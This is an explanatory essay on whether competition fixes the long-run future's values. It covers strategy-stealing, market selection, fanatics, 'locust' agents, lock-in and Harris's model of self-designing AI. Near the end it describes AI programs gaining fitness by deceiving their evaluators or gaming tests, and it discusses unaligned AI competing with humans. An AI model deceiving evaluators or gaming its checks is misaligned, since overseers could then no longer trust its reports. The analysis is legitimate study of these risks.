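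Hanson expects this of biological and artificial descendants alike, and under almost any form of government. If a world state decided who could reproduce, selection would favour those best at winning its approval. He sees no way to avoid this except stopping evolution, which he thinks would mean giving up too much.

Hanson also warns against taking comfort in the common idea that people can spread their influence in ways unrelated to having descendants. Suppose you make the colour purple more popular. If the habits and traits that led you to promote purple leave fewer successors than their rivals, purple's promoters will decline, and then purple will too. In a note added later the same day, Hanson allowed that there may be many equilibria, and that in some of them maximising reproduction might also serve other values. He thought such an equilibrium could be hard to sustain for long.

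Hanson's prediction has a gap. He says selection favours creatures that behave *as if* they had accurate beliefs and wanted many descendants. But a creature that wants something else, and sees that having many descendants is the way to get it, behaves exactly the same way.

### Compete first, spend later

The AI researcher Paul Christiano built an argument on this equivalence in 2013. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, and Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, both examine it closely. It goes roughly as follows:

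1. An agent that cares about the distant future has reason to survive, gather resources and defend them, whatever it wants the future to contain. Someone who hopes to fill the universe with happy people won't begin by cheering up the neighbours while a rival takes all the land.
2. Agents that plan backwards from distant goals therefore compete in much the same way, and selection can't tell their goals apart.
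3. The past looks different because evolution never produced such planners. Animals follow short-range drives, so the ones that gather most are the ones with a drive to gather. Values also copy badly. Parents can't choose what their children will care about, and a foundation that grows by hiring drifts towards the values of the people it can hire.
4. If future agents can choose their successors' values, those who care most about the future will have the most influence on it. Patient investors accumulate more wealth, for example, and people who want to shape the next century may have more children. Selection thus favours patience, and is neutral about what patient agents are waiting for.
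5. Wishes about one's own near future fade away. What remains is what people want for the long run, which Christiano expected to be only modestly worse than his own values, judged by those values.

As Tomasik notes, Carl Shulman had made a similar argument about space in 2012. If one civilisation wants to fill the galaxies with happy lives and its neighbour only wants to spread, the first can spread almost as fast as the second and start creating happy lives when there is nothing left to claim. Its seeds need to carry some extra instructions, which might slow them by one part in a trillion. After ten billion light-years they would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, much less than the differences chance would cause anyway.

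In an endless universe, even this tiny handicap would eventually decide the outcome. But the expansion of space carries most galaxies out of reach before anyone could get to them, so settlement ends while the handicap is still negligible. The first civilisation would also have no reason to burn up the last galaxies it settled, since it would have nowhere further to go.

Under this argument, most of Hanson's account of the frontier still holds, and everyone there has to hurry, but colonists can stop hurrying after the frontier has passed. They must, however, keep a purpose intact for billions of years without acting on it, so Assadi's worry about the burden of ensuring faithful successors applies fully here.

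### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano later named and defined the idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019), which considers humans competing with an "unaligned" AI, meaning one whose goals people don't share. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has a comparable strategy that would give them about as much "flexible influence", the kind that is useful for many different goals. More generally, the assumption is that agents with any values can compete equally well by copying the best competitive strategy.

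The name comes from game theory. In some games, the second player provably has no winning strategy, because if there were one, the first player could make a harmless opening move and then use it herself.

Suppose people with good aims hold 99% of all resources and a hostile AI holds 1%. The people could divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI, and have every group copy whatever the AI does. On average, each group would do as well as the AI, so the people with good aims would keep 99% of the total. Values would then be a neutral trait, with a pass-through of one.

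### What a market selects for

Christiano's claim about patience has an exact counterpart in economics. An old conjecture holds that markets favour traders with accurate beliefs, who take wealth from the others until prices reflect their beliefs. In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) work out when this is true, building on their own earlier results and those of the economist Alvaro Sandroni (2000).

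In their model, traders live for ever and receive an income in every period, and chance decides which of several states the world is in. Each trader has three characteristics:

- A discount factor β, between 0 and 1, which is the weight she gives to the next period compared with this one. A patient trader has a β close to 1.
- A belief about how probable each state is.
- A payoff function, which describes how much she gains from each amount of consumption and therefore how much she dislikes risk.

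Her survival index is

s = log β − D

where D measures the error in her beliefs. If p is the true probability of a state and q is the probability she gives it, D is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all the states. It is zero when she is exactly right and positive otherwise. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market "vanishes", meaning that her consumption shrinks towards nothing.

For example, suppose the state depends on a fair coin. Ann knows that the coin is fair and has a discount factor of 0.96, which gives her an index of −0.041. Ben has a discount factor of 0.98 but thinks the coin lands heads 55% of the time, which gives him an index of −0.025. Ben's patience outweighs his mistake, so Ann vanishes. If both have logarithmic payoff functions, the ratio of Ben's consumption to Ann's grows by about 1.6% per period and doubles in about 45 periods. If Ben thought the coin landed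 heads 70% of the time, his index would be −0.107 and he would vanish instead.

The index doesn't include the payoff function, so two traders with equal patience and equally accurate beliefs have the same index even if one seeks risk and the other avoids it. This is close to what the optimists need, since competition here selects traders for patience and accuracy regardless of their tastes. Hanson's model of the frontier has a similar feature, because colonists in a steadily moving wave have unlimited patience for investments whose returns keep up with the wave.

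The theorem needs complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible future state. Patient traders win by buying such claims from impatient ones, who voluntarily pledge their future income to consume more today. Without complete markets, the result can fail, and *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that payoff functions can then affect who survives. Real markets are far from complete. For example, no exchange sells a claim on a thousand acres in the year 3000 that pays only if a particular alliance is in power.

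The theorem also assumes that total resources stay within fixed limits. Blume and Easley say that their conclusions survive slow growth but may fail if growth is too fast, and a civilisation spreading through space might grow fast. A payoff function also describes a taste for consuming a single good, so it can't represent a wish that other people be happy, or that the universe contain more paperclips. The market results therefore make the claim about patience precise, but support the claim about ultimate values only by analogy.

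### Doubts about saving now and spending later

Bostrom had considered a version of the save-and-spend plan in 2004 and gave three reasons to distrust it. Powerful competitors might seize what the eudaemonic agents had saved, by force or by getting laws passed in their favour. Eudaemonic agents might also lose their values over time, or have successors who did not share them, faster than other agents adopted those values. The third reason applies even if property is safe and values are stable. If a million people want conscious, playful minds to exist in the far future, each knows that a single contribution will make almost no difference, so they may all spend their money on something else and end up with a result none of them wanted.

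Open conflict might harm the eudaemonic agents less than one would expect. Bostrom sees no reason why a war would pit all of them against all of their competitors. Alliances would probably be mixed. If advanced minds could commit permanently and verifiably to an ally, some eudaemonic agents would bargain their way into the winning coalition and be safe from then on.

Tomasik thinks Christiano's argument makes it plausible that altruism won't disappear, but doubts that patience will give altruists an advantage. Companies and rich families already plan well enough to hold on to power, and it's hard to see how caring about events a million years away would help anyone displace them. Egoists can also be patient, since a person who expects to live for a billion years has selfish reasons to care about the next million. Much of today's altruism also comes from emotions that evolved as by-products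 of something else, and competition could remove those while leaving strategic altruism in place.

Tomasik guesses that the balance between egoism and altruism will be much the same as it is among powerful people today. He gives little weight to theoretical arguments for a dramatic change, because it is easy to think of convincing ones for opposite conclusions. The same caution applies to the pessimists' models.

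The cryptographer Wei Dai raised other objections in the comments on Christiano's 2019 post, one of which concerns how much people care about the long run. Christiano had suggested comparing only each side's long-term preferences. An AI that cared more about the future would get a one-time advantage, after which strategy-stealing would work as before. But that advantage can be large. Suppose humans hold 90% of resources and devote a tenth of them to the long run, while an AI holds 10% and devotes everything to it. The AI then has more than half of the long-run influence, 10 parts to 9. Dai argued that this is a real loss if people would have given the future more weight after thinking it over.

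Dai also doubted that people can steal a strategy they don't understand. An AI that defers to its owner's wishes will respect the owner's mistakes, and a hostile AI can take advantage of them. Christiano replied that the owner doesn't need to understand the plan. She can tell her AI to make money and make sure she stays in control of it. Dai answered that Christiano had earlier described obedient AI in terms of much narrower requests, such as arranging a meeting. To Dai, he seemed to rely on narrow requests to argue that it was safe and on broad ones to argue that it was competitive. Christiano said he had always meant what a person would want on reflection.

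The exchange left both of them somewhat confused about the other's position, but Christiano clarified that he had made the assumption for the sake of argument. He agreed that it could fail, for example if people gave their resources to an unaligned AI because that "seemed like a good idea at the time".

### Patient people with terrible aims

Step 5 of Christiano's argument is the easiest to attack. If selection favours patience, the people who care about the future will end up controlling it, and some of them are fanatics.

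Crawford examines this with the replicator equation, a standard tool of evolutionary game theory:

rate of change of x = x × (f − f̄)

Here x is a group's share of the population, f is the rate at which the group spreads, and f̄ is the average rate across the whole population. A group's share grows when it spreads faster than average and shrinks when it spreads more slowly.

At first there are only two groups. "Aligned longtermists", who care about the far future and roughly share Christiano's values, start at 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5. Everyone else spreads at a rate of 1. The longtermists pass 10% after about five steps, reach 60% after ten, and eventually make up the whole population.

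Crawford then adds a group of fanatics, who start at 0.2% of the population but spread at a rate of 1.8. The longtermists' share still rises at first, peaking just above 20% after about eight steps, by which time the fanatics have half the population. It then falls to about 5% after fifteen steps. Without the fanatics, it would have been about 95%.

The rates are invented, and Crawford admits that no fanatical group is likely to spread faster than the longtermists forever. But the longtermists are also unlikely to always spread faster than every fanatical group. Fanatics tend to do well in frightening times, when people want a simple creed and a group to belong to. Longtermists may also hold back from drastic action because they take its possible consequences more seriously, know how little they can predict, and suspect their own values are mistaken. Someone who cares only about the next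 few years has fewer of these scruples, and may change the distant future without meaning to.

Another of Crawford's examples is more encouraging. Longtermists start at 5% and always spread at a rate of 1.5, while ten fanatical groups start at 9.5% each. The fanatical groups take turns spreading at 2, and the other nine spread at 0.8. The longtermists are never the fastest-growing group, but they eventually outnumber the fanatics because each fanatical group averages only 0.92. A brief surge of fanaticism is therefore weak evidence about who will win in the end.

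The model takes the rates of spread as given, so it can't show whether fanatics spread faster. It does show that Christiano's argument needs more than the success of patient values. Good values must also either spread at least as well as other patient values or already hold a large share when selection becomes neutral.

### Races nobody wants, and rivals who enjoy them

In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two problems with competition that people often conflate. One is the negative-sum race, in which every competitor ends up worse off than under some available alternative. For example, two countries might build enormous arsenals although both would prefer small ones, or space colonists might burn whole star systems for speed although they would all rather go slower and have more left at the end. Everyone in such a race has a reason to end it,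 so a credible agreement would solve the problem. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about such agreements, partly because better technology may make promises easier to verify and enforce.

Second, some values may be a handicap in themselves, in which case strategy-stealing fails. Carlsmith's main example is a "locust", an agent that wants to grow and consume resources as fast as possible and has no further use for them. Suppose burning a galaxy lets an agent reach the next one 1% faster. A utilitarian would rather keep the galaxy for happy lives, and a paperclip maximiser, the stock example of an AI with a pointless goal, would rather keep it for paperclips. Those two can agree to slow down, but neither can make that agreement with a locust, because the locust wants to burn the galaxy.

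The size of the boost matters a great deal. Shulman's handicap of one part in a trillion left the kinder civilisation a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years. A handicap of 1% would leave it a hundred million light-years behind. It could keep up by burning galaxies too, but it would then have fewer left to enjoy later. Strategy-stealing would preserve its share of the territory but destroy much of the territory's value.

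Locusts are an extreme case, and Carlsmith admits that they are "a little cheat-sy". Nobody has shown that competition would produce one, and among all possible values, some are bound to beat any given rival. But the pressure also works gradually. An agent that comes to value power or growth slightly for its own sake may gain a slight advantage, and its successors may go further in the same direction. Hanson's descendants who simply value descendants would have gone very far in that direction.

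Carlsmith lists several other ways for strategy-stealing to fail, most of which need no exotic rival:

- Good agents may refuse to lie, cheat or steal.
- The most competitive strategy may itself involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, which good agents count as a cost and others don't.
- Good agents may have something fragile to protect, such as biological humans.
- Agents who don't mind what their successors value save the expense of controlling it.
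- Some values may be easier than others to persuade people of.
- Careless agents may move faster than those who stop to reflect, even when the careless are making mistakes by their own standards.

Some of these can work in either direction. A bad agent may have scruples or weak points of its own, and honesty can be an asset when partners can choose whom to deal with. Carlsmith still thinks the assumption may well be false in important ways. He also thinks the best futures would need limits on competition from locust-like values, although he finds the power to impose such limits frightening.

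### Whether cheap defence would limit the loss

How much the locusts could take depends on whether defence dominance holds, meaning that keeping territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it. If it does, agents with other values can settle a galaxy, use a small share of its resources to guard it, and use the rest as they like. If not, they face an arms race with an opponent that values building weapons for its own sake.

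A commenter on Carlsmith's talk puts the chance of defence dominance in space at perhaps 80%, and concludes that letting locusts loose would reduce the future's expected value by about 20%. The estimate holds if locusts take almost everything when defence is weak and almost nothing when it is strong. Carlsmith is surprised at how confident people are about the military balance between galaxies, and nobody has any experience of it. Still, the estimate usefully corrects the idea that one successful predator must end up with everything.

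But easy defence protects only what someone already holds. Bostrom points out that enforcing existing property rights won't stop the fastest colonists from taking most of the unclaimed territory. So kinder agents need both defence dominance, to keep the galaxies they reach, and enough time to reach a fair number of them, as Shulman argues they would have. The commenter similarly notes that a race to launch the first probes would penalise anyone who wanted to think before setting out.

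The commenter also mentions vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that would spread from a single point and destroy everything in its path. If someone could trigger it deliberately, an agent with very few resources could threaten everyone, and a well-guarded border would not protect against it.

### When competition produces kindness

Competition can sometimes promote good values. Human affection, the sense of fairness and anger at cheats all evolved among creatures competing hard to survive. A group whose members trust each other can beat a larger number of individuals who don't, so competition between groups can favour the feelings that hold a group together. The same could happen among AI systems or whatever other successors we have.

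Whether selection rewards cooperation would depend on the circumstances. No competitor can be so strong that it can ignore all the others combined. Cooperation has to bring gains that fighting would not. The parties also need to be able to communicate, remember who cheated and punish cheating. Less obviously, they can't be too clever. "Don't steal" is a useful rule for people who have no time to calculate whether a particular theft would benefit them, but a mind that could do that calculation correctly every time would not need the rule.

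Several of these conditions might not hold for advanced AI. One system could become far more powerful than the rest. Systems that could read each other's thoughts would be unable to lie, so they would have little use for honesty as a virtue, and systems that could merge would not need to learn to get along. They might cooperate far better than humans do yet have nothing we would recognise as a conscience.

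Even if the conditions hold, the kindness may not extend to the powerless. Tomasik expects cooperation among powerful agents to continue and probably to grow, because it helps them succeed, but is unsure whether compassion for the powerless will survive. Humans evolved affection and a sense of fairness, yet they also built factory farms. In a world run by much more powerful minds, humans could be in the position that farmed animals are in now.

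There is also a difference between a friend and a reliable business partner. Someone who cooperates only because it benefits them will stop when it no longer does, and noticing that change takes little intelligence. Companies have reputations and keep their agreements, but a world of companies with no people in them would be as empty as the one Bostrom describes.

Whether a world of locusts would contain conscious beings may depend less on kindness than on how consciousness works. Carlsmith suggests that consciousness might come with any mind that can model itself and the world. If so, even this world would contain a lot of it, because locusts need to be intelligent enough to build spaceships. He is less hopeful about pleasure. Agents in such a world would still have preferences and sometimes satisfy them, but they would also still have wars.

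## Finding whether competition leads to one outcome or several

We can't predict the eventual winner just from knowing that selection operates and what it favors today. What it favors may depend on which competitors are already common, and the fittest possible competitor may never appear. Selection removes the influence of starting conditions only where all of them lead to the same end state.

### A population that forgets its past

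The neuroscientist Kenneth Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, reviews a standard model from biology in which the starting point does disappear. In this selection-mutation model, each type multiplies at a fixed rate, and a fixed fraction of its offspring belong to other types. Suppose there are two types, with fitness 1.1 and 1.0, and 1% of each type's offspring belong to the other. If the fitter type's share is x, its share in the next generation is

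(0.99 × 1.1x + 0.01 × (1 − x)) / (1.1x + 1 − x)

When the fitter type makes up 90% of the population, selection raises its share to about 90.8% and mutation brings it back to 90%. The population settles at about this mix from any start. After fifty generations, the fitter type reaches 85% if it begins at 1%, and falls to 90% if it begins at 99%. After a hundred generations the two populations differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Once a population is close to the final mix, the remaining gap halves about every seven generations.

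There is only one outcome because each type can arise from the other. With more types, the condition is that every type can arise from every other, directly or through intermediates. (At least one type must also sometimes breed true, or the population might rotate through the types for ever.)

The result changes when this condition fails. Without any mutation, average fitness rises until every survivor is as fit as the fittest type present at the start. The starting types can also matter when mutation runs in only one direction. If a type with fitness 1.2 can arise only from the 1.1 type, and the 1.0 type never mutates, a population founded entirely by the 1.0 type will never produce the 1.2 type.

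Even if competition can lead to only one outcome, the fittest type need not win. Fitness can be pictured as height on a landscape where similar designs lie close together. Offspring born on a narrow peak soon fall off it, while those born on a broad hill mostly stay on it. In Harris's version with two variable traits, a lineage whose typical mutation is as large as the width of its peak grows at only 38% of the rate at the summit, compared with 90% if the peak is ten times as wide. The broad hill therefore wins even if it is only half as high, an effect biologists call "survival of the flattest".

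### When it pays to match the majority

Unlike in the selection-mutation model, the fitness of a custom, language or technical standard usually depends on how common it is, as it did for the two hostile strains of yeast. Suppose that traders meet at random and do business only if they follow the same convention. Type A earns 3 when it meets another A, type B earns 2 when it meets another B, and mismatched pairs earn nothing. If A's share of the traders is p, A earns 3p on average and B earns 2(1 − p). If earnings determine growth, A grows faster than B only when p is above 40%.

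If A starts with a 38% share, each A earns 1.14 and each B earns 1.24, so A shrinks, which lowers its earnings further until it disappears. If A starts with 42%, each A earns 1.26 and each B earns 1.16, so A takes over. A difference of four percentage points in A's starting share therefore becomes a difference of 100 points in its final share, a pass-through of 25.

The worse type can also win. In a population of all Bs, everyone earns 2, while in a population of all As, everyone would earn 3. But if only 10% switch to A, they earn 0.3 and the remaining Bs earn 1.8. Chance might eventually carry a small population over the 40% line, although selection works against this. Mutation doesn't restore a single outcome here, because if 1% of each type's offspring switch, a population that is almost all B stays that way, even though each type can arise from the other. The unique outcome in the earlier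 model therefore depended on fixed fitness as well as mutation.

The number of end states also depends on who meets whom. Suppose a fraction r of everyone's meetings are with their own type and the rest are random. A few As in a world of Bs earn about 3r each, against 2 for a B. If r is above two-thirds, As spread from any starting share, and a world of Bs is no longer an end state. Founders of a better convention may therefore have a better chance if they settle in one town instead of scattering across the country.

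### Technologies that improve as they spread

Many technologies become more useful or cheaper as more people adopt them, which economists call increasing returns. W. Brian Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, studied how two such technologies compete when customers arrive in random order and half naturally prefer each one. A short guide, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, explains that the market eventually reaches a point after which every newcomer chooses the same technology, whatever she would naturally prefer.

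For example, suppose each customer values her favourite technology 10 units more than the alternative, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds one unit to its value. While the technologies are nearly level, each customer chooses her favourite and the lead changes at random. Once one technology leads by 11 adopters, every customer chooses it, whatever her taste. It takes 121 customers on average to reach that lead. If a sponsor gives one technology five adopters at the outset, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 73%. Adding five adopters once the rival is fifty ahead changes nothing. If earlier adopters added no value, customers would always choose their favourite, the market would approach an even split, and the effect of the five extra adopters would fade.

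Arthur concluded that the winning technology need not be the most efficient, that the usual knowledge of supply and demand isn't enough to predict the winner, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies can't easily dislodge it. Foresight may add to these problems, because customers who expect a technology to win have another reason to choose it.

The best-known example is the layout of the typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David 1985) traces it to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys so that the metal bars carrying the letters would jam less often. The arms maker E. Remington and Sons took on the machine in 1873 and finished the design. In 1880 the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rivals had already found ways to avoid the jamming, and some offered an "Ideal" keyboard whose main row was enough to type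 over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these rival machines began to offer QWERTY too.

David gives three reasons why QWERTY prevailed. First, a typewriter was worth more to an office if typists already knew its layout, and a layout was worth more to a typist if offices already had the machines. Second, each new user therefore lowered the cost of QWERTY for everyone else. Third, typists found it hard to relearn a layout, while manufacturers could change theirs cheaply. Touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s, was designed for Remington's QWERTY keyboard from the beginning, so a slight early lead may have decided which layout won.

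David compares the process to drawing balls from an urn. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the urn starts with one red and one white ball, the share of red eventually settles, and it is equally likely to settle anywhere between zero and one. The early draws have the most influence on where it settles. If a colour's advantage grows faster than its share, one colour takes over almost completely, but nobody can predict which.

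### Which lock-ins are costly

David thought competition had settled on "the wrong system", the QWERTY keyboard. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which switching to the rival Dvorak keyboard repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days. But Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. *The Dvorak Keyboard*, a history hosted at MIT, reports that the Navy experiments were biased at best. Three ergonomic studies put Dvorak's average advantage at about 2–6%, far below the 20–40% in a 1980s Apple advertisement that David quotes.

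Liebowitz and Margolis generalised their objection in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. Some accidents have lasting but harmless effects, as when a child happens to part her hair on the left and keeps doing so. Others lead to results that people later regret, although nobody could have known better at the time. Liebowitz and Margolis think that only a third kind counts as a market failure, where people knew of a better, affordable alternative and didn't take it. They consider such cases rare, because whoever spots the better alternative can usually profit from it.

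In Arthur's example, the first customer gains 10 from technology A and only 4 from B, but B becomes better once enough people have adopted it. Arthur expects everyone to choose A. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that if someone owned B, they could pay early customers to adopt it and recover the money from later ones. With 100 customers, the owner of B could profitably spend up to 2,090 on these payments, while the owner of A could spend no more than 1,450.

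Their account of home video recorders supports their view. Sony launched its Betamax format in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for two years. The rival VHS format arrived in 1977 with tapes that ran for four hours against Betamax's two, and outsold it within months. Even with increasing returns, an early lead didn't protect a product that most buyers liked less.

But the dispute is mainly about whether markets choose badly, not whether they could have chosen otherwise. Even harmless path dependence means several outcomes were possible. In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, Kay (2013) disputes that QWERTY was an accident, arguing that it and its foreign variants, such as the French AZERTY, were highly efficient solutions to the problems their makers faced. If he is right, a second run of history might well produce QWERTY again.

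The remedy that Liebowitz and Margolis propose is also limited when the benefits lie in the far future. An owner can profit from a better video format because buyers will pay for it within a few years. But nobody can own a form of government and collect from the people who will enjoy it in five centuries. And if a choice of technology decides whether future minds are conscious, those minds can't bid on it. Avoidable mistakes may be rare among consumer goods but common where the beneficiaries have no money or do not yet exist.

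### Deluded bakers

One argument for a single outcome is that competition will eventually leave only agents who maximise their own payoffs. This argument fails in many situations where competitors respond to one another. Suppose two bakers sell the same bread, which costs nothing to make, and the price is 12 minus the total number of loaves they bake. If both understand the market, each bakes 4 loaves and earns 16. Now suppose one of them wrongly believes the price is 15 minus the total. She bakes 6, and her rival, who knows she will, cuts back to 3. The price falls to 3, so she earns 18 and he earns 9.

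In *What to maximize if you must*, the economists Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) study games in which players choose from a continuous range, such as how much to bake, and can have biases of any strength in either direction, such as optimism and pessimism or altruism and spite. They prove that in almost every such game, and for almost every family of biases, some degree of bias increases a player's actual payoff. Selection that rewards actual payoffs will therefore not produce a population of pure payoff maximisers in these games.

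A bias has a direct effect on what the player does and an indirect effect on how others respond. A slight bias moves the player only a little away from her best choice, so she loses very little directly, but she can gain much more from how others respond. If the deluded baker overestimates the starting price by 0.3, she loses about 0.02 if her rival doesn't react but gains 0.38 if he does.

The starting point may not matter. *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, the companion paper by Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), gives two conditions under which a population converges on one particular degree of bias from any start that includes every degree. First, the game between any two types, each with its own degree of bias, must have only one equilibrium. Second, repeatedly discarding types that do worse than some other type against every remaining opponent must leave only one type.

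The bakery meets both conditions, and competition there leads to one outcome. If bakers of every type meet at random and the more successful ones multiply, the population ends up overestimating the starting price by 2.4. Each baker then makes 4.8 loaves and earns about 11.5, less than the 16 that two accurate bakers would each earn. But an accurate newcomer would earn only 10.2, so the overestimate persists.

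The argument depends on rivals having some idea of each other's biases. If the baker's rivals knew nothing of her optimism, it would only lose her money. Heifetz and colleagues show that biases can still survive if people's preferences are visible in only some of their dealings, or if they have to pay to signal them. The argument also explains why accurate beliefs help traders to survive in Blume and Easley's model of markets. Traders in that model take prices as given, so they don't back down in response to another trader's bias.

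The result partly corrects the pessimistic view that competition will remove everything except the wish to compete. A known sense of fairness or readiness to take revenge may help an agent precisely because she won't abandon it when acting on it harms her interests. But selection determines which bias survives, and it may favor spite.

### Competition without a winner

Sometimes no type can keep its lead. Suppose cheats exploit trusting traders, trusting traders outgrow wary ones because they save the cost of checking, and wary traders outdo cheats. As in rock-paper-scissors, each type loses to one of the others, so when one type becomes common, the type that beats it can spread.

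The long-run outcome depends on how much the winner of each encounter gains and how much the loser loses. In the simplest model, if the winner gains more than the loser loses, the swings get smaller and the population settles at a third of each type from any starting mix that includes all three. If gains and losses are equal, the cycle continues indefinitely, and the size of its swings depends on the starting mix. If the loser loses more than the winner gains, the swings grow until each type in turn nearly fills the population.

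Growing swings are dangerous in a finite population because a type reduced to a few members can die out by chance. If A dies out, B loses its only enemy and eliminates C. Anyone who wants B to prevail should therefore help C when A is scarce, even though B will later eliminate C.

### Two states and their citizens

States may also have more than one possible future under competition. At a workshop in July 2025, the political scientist Morgan MacInnes presented work with Allan Dafoe on how technology can lead states to treat their own citizens worse. According to Schaeffer's notes, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (2025), MacInnes argued that a society's institutions affect both its citizens' welfare and its success against other societies. Selection therefore acts on institutions, and if competition is strong enough, even a harmless-looking technology can reduce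 welfare by favoring institutions that limit welfare.

Liam Patell of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, spoke next and disagreed. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* reports that Patell used evolutionary game theory to show that competition can have equilibria that preserve citizens' welfare, for example when only two states compete.

A textbook game shows how such an equilibrium can exist under rivalry. Two states each gain 3 units of competitive strength per round while both protect their citizens, and 1 while neither does. If only one state drops its protections, it gains 4 and the other gains 0. Suppose each state protects its citizens until the other stops, and then stops for good. Dropping protections first gains a state 1 extra unit in the current round but loses it 2 in every later one. This brings no net gain if the chance that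 the rivalry continues after each round is at least one in three. With many states, it may be harder to punish one offender without also hurting those that still protect their citizens.

The same game has another equilibrium in which neither state ever protects anyone. The existence of a good equilibrium therefore refutes the claim that competition must destroy welfare, but leaves open whether the states will reach it. Early agreements and expectations could strongly affect which equilibrium they reach, as they do in the coordination game.

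It also matters whether two rivals will remain. Levine and Modica (2013) argue in *Anti-Malthus* that because societies expand through conflict, the long run favours institutions that produce a large surplus and direct it towards state power, rather than those that maximise welfare or output per person. The theory predicts long periods of domination by a single state, ended by occasional bad luck, according to the abstract for a talk on it at Caltech's *Bray Theory Workshop*. If so, a balance between two states that preserves welfare may not last long enough to affect the far future.

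### Programs that design their successors

Biological mutations are mostly small and roughly reversible, but an AI that designs its own successor could change almost everything at once, and its descendants might never return to an earlier design. Harris therefore replaces the selection-mutation model with a tree in which each point is a program and each branch leads, with a certain probability, to a successor it might design. People decide a program's fitness, which is how much computing power its descendants receive, but they don't control which successors it proposes.

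Fitness need not rise in a tree of programs that design their successors. If every program designs exactly one successor and each is a little worse than the last, average fitness falls, perhaps to zero. A program's own fitness is also a poor guide to how well its descendants will do, since a very fit program may design useless successors.

Harris measures those prospects with the lineage exponent, which is the long-run average factor by which a program's line of descendants multiplies in each generation. If Z(s) is the size of the line after s generations, the exponent is the value that

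Z(s)^(1/s)

approaches as s grows. Suppose one program has fitness 2 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while another has fitness 0.5 and its descendants have 1.2. Their exponents are 1 and 1.2. The second line starts with a quarter as many offspring, overtakes the first after nine generations, and eventually makes up nearly the whole population.

A program's exponent is either the same as its ancestor's or lower, because the ancestor's line includes the program's own line. When every line has an exponent, lines with a lower exponent than their ancestor's shrink towards zero, even if they do well for a while.

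The exponents of some lines never settle because good and bad periods alternate, and each lasts much longer than all the earlier ones combined. Two such lines may forever take turns making up nearly the whole population. This resembles rock-paper-scissors, except that neither line's success depends on how common the other is.

### Locked copies and the highest reachable fitness

To guarantee that fitness rises to its maximum, Harris adds a condition called locking. Every program must have at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and only produces more copies of the same kind. η can be small, but it must be the same for every program.

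If this holds and fitness has an upper limit, average fitness approaches the highest value that programs reachable from the starting program can attain or come arbitrarily close to. For any level just below that maximum, some reachable program has fitness above the level, and its locked copies keep multiplying at a rate above it. Programs that are not locked may be just as fit, but they lose at least a fraction η of their offspring to locked lines in every generation. If the level is close enough to the maximum, the locked lines above it therefore outgrow everything else, and eventually almost every program is a locked copy.

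A weaker condition, that each program has some probability η of designing a successor at least as fit as itself, doesn't guarantee this. Under that condition, average growth over many generations can't stay below η times the maximum, but fitness may keep rising and falling. Locking doesn't guarantee it either if fitness has no upper limit. A new program may be so fit that it far outnumbers all the earlier locked copies and then fills much of the next generation with useless offspring.

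An early choice can limit the fitness that later selection can reach. In one of Harris's examples, the starting program has fitness 1. Its successors gain or lose 1/2 with equal probability, their successors gain or lose 1/4, and the steps keep halving. A line that goes up at the first step can approach a fitness of 2, but one that goes down can never exceed 1, even if it goes up at every later step.

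Whether an early design choice matters for the world depends on whether anyone else makes a better one. If one company starts on the lower branch and another on the upper, the second company's programs eventually take over and the first company's choice has no lasting effect. If all companies start on the lower branch, the whole future has a lower ceiling. An early choice therefore has the most influence when everyone copies it or when a rule bans the alternative everywhere.

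Even if a population converges to the highest fitness, there could be several kinds of winner, because two lines of descent might approach the same maximum with different designs and values. Harris notes that the population may never settle on one line.

People can also affect the result by changing what they reward. In another version of the model, a program's fitness is the sum of its real capability and its skill at deceiving its evaluators, and the two develop independently. With locking and a limit on fitness, evolution maximises both. Harris suggests basing reproduction on automated performance tests instead of human judgement. Programs might still learn to game the tests, but selection would no longer specifically favour those that deceive people.

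High fitness doesn't make a population of programs safe. If programs' average value to people varies smoothly with fitness and stays within limits, the population's expected value approaches the average value at maximum fitness. But if a single badly flawed program could cause a catastrophe, the harm from even a vanishing share of such programs might outweigh everything else.

The model leaves out much of what could produce several outcomes. Its programs don't communicate, form alliances or respond to one another, and a program's fitness doesn't depend on how common it is, so nothing like the coordination game can occur. Lines also can't merge or borrow parts of each other's code. Borrowing would make early choices less important, because a company on the lower branch could copy what it needed from the upper one. The model also makes the strong assumption that a locked copy keeps its fitness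 forever. A company can run an old model unchanged for decades, but it can't ensure that customers will still want it.

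## Estimating how long the starting point matters

Even if every starting point leads to the same end state, the starting point affects the world until selection reaches that state. That may take three weeks in a jar of yeast, while a large population that has settled on a convention may keep it for longer than the stars will burn.

### How fast a small advantage spreads

The quick yeast was one and a half times as fit as its rival, a far larger advantage than most competitors enjoy. Suppose instead that one type leaves e^s successors for every one its rival leaves. For small s this is about 1 + s, so s = 0.01 means an advantage of about 1%. The odds of the favoured type, meaning its share divided by everyone else's, then multiply by e^s each generation:

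odds after t generations = starting odds × e^(st)

Solving for t gives the time it takes to reach any milestone:

t = ln(final odds / starting odds) / s

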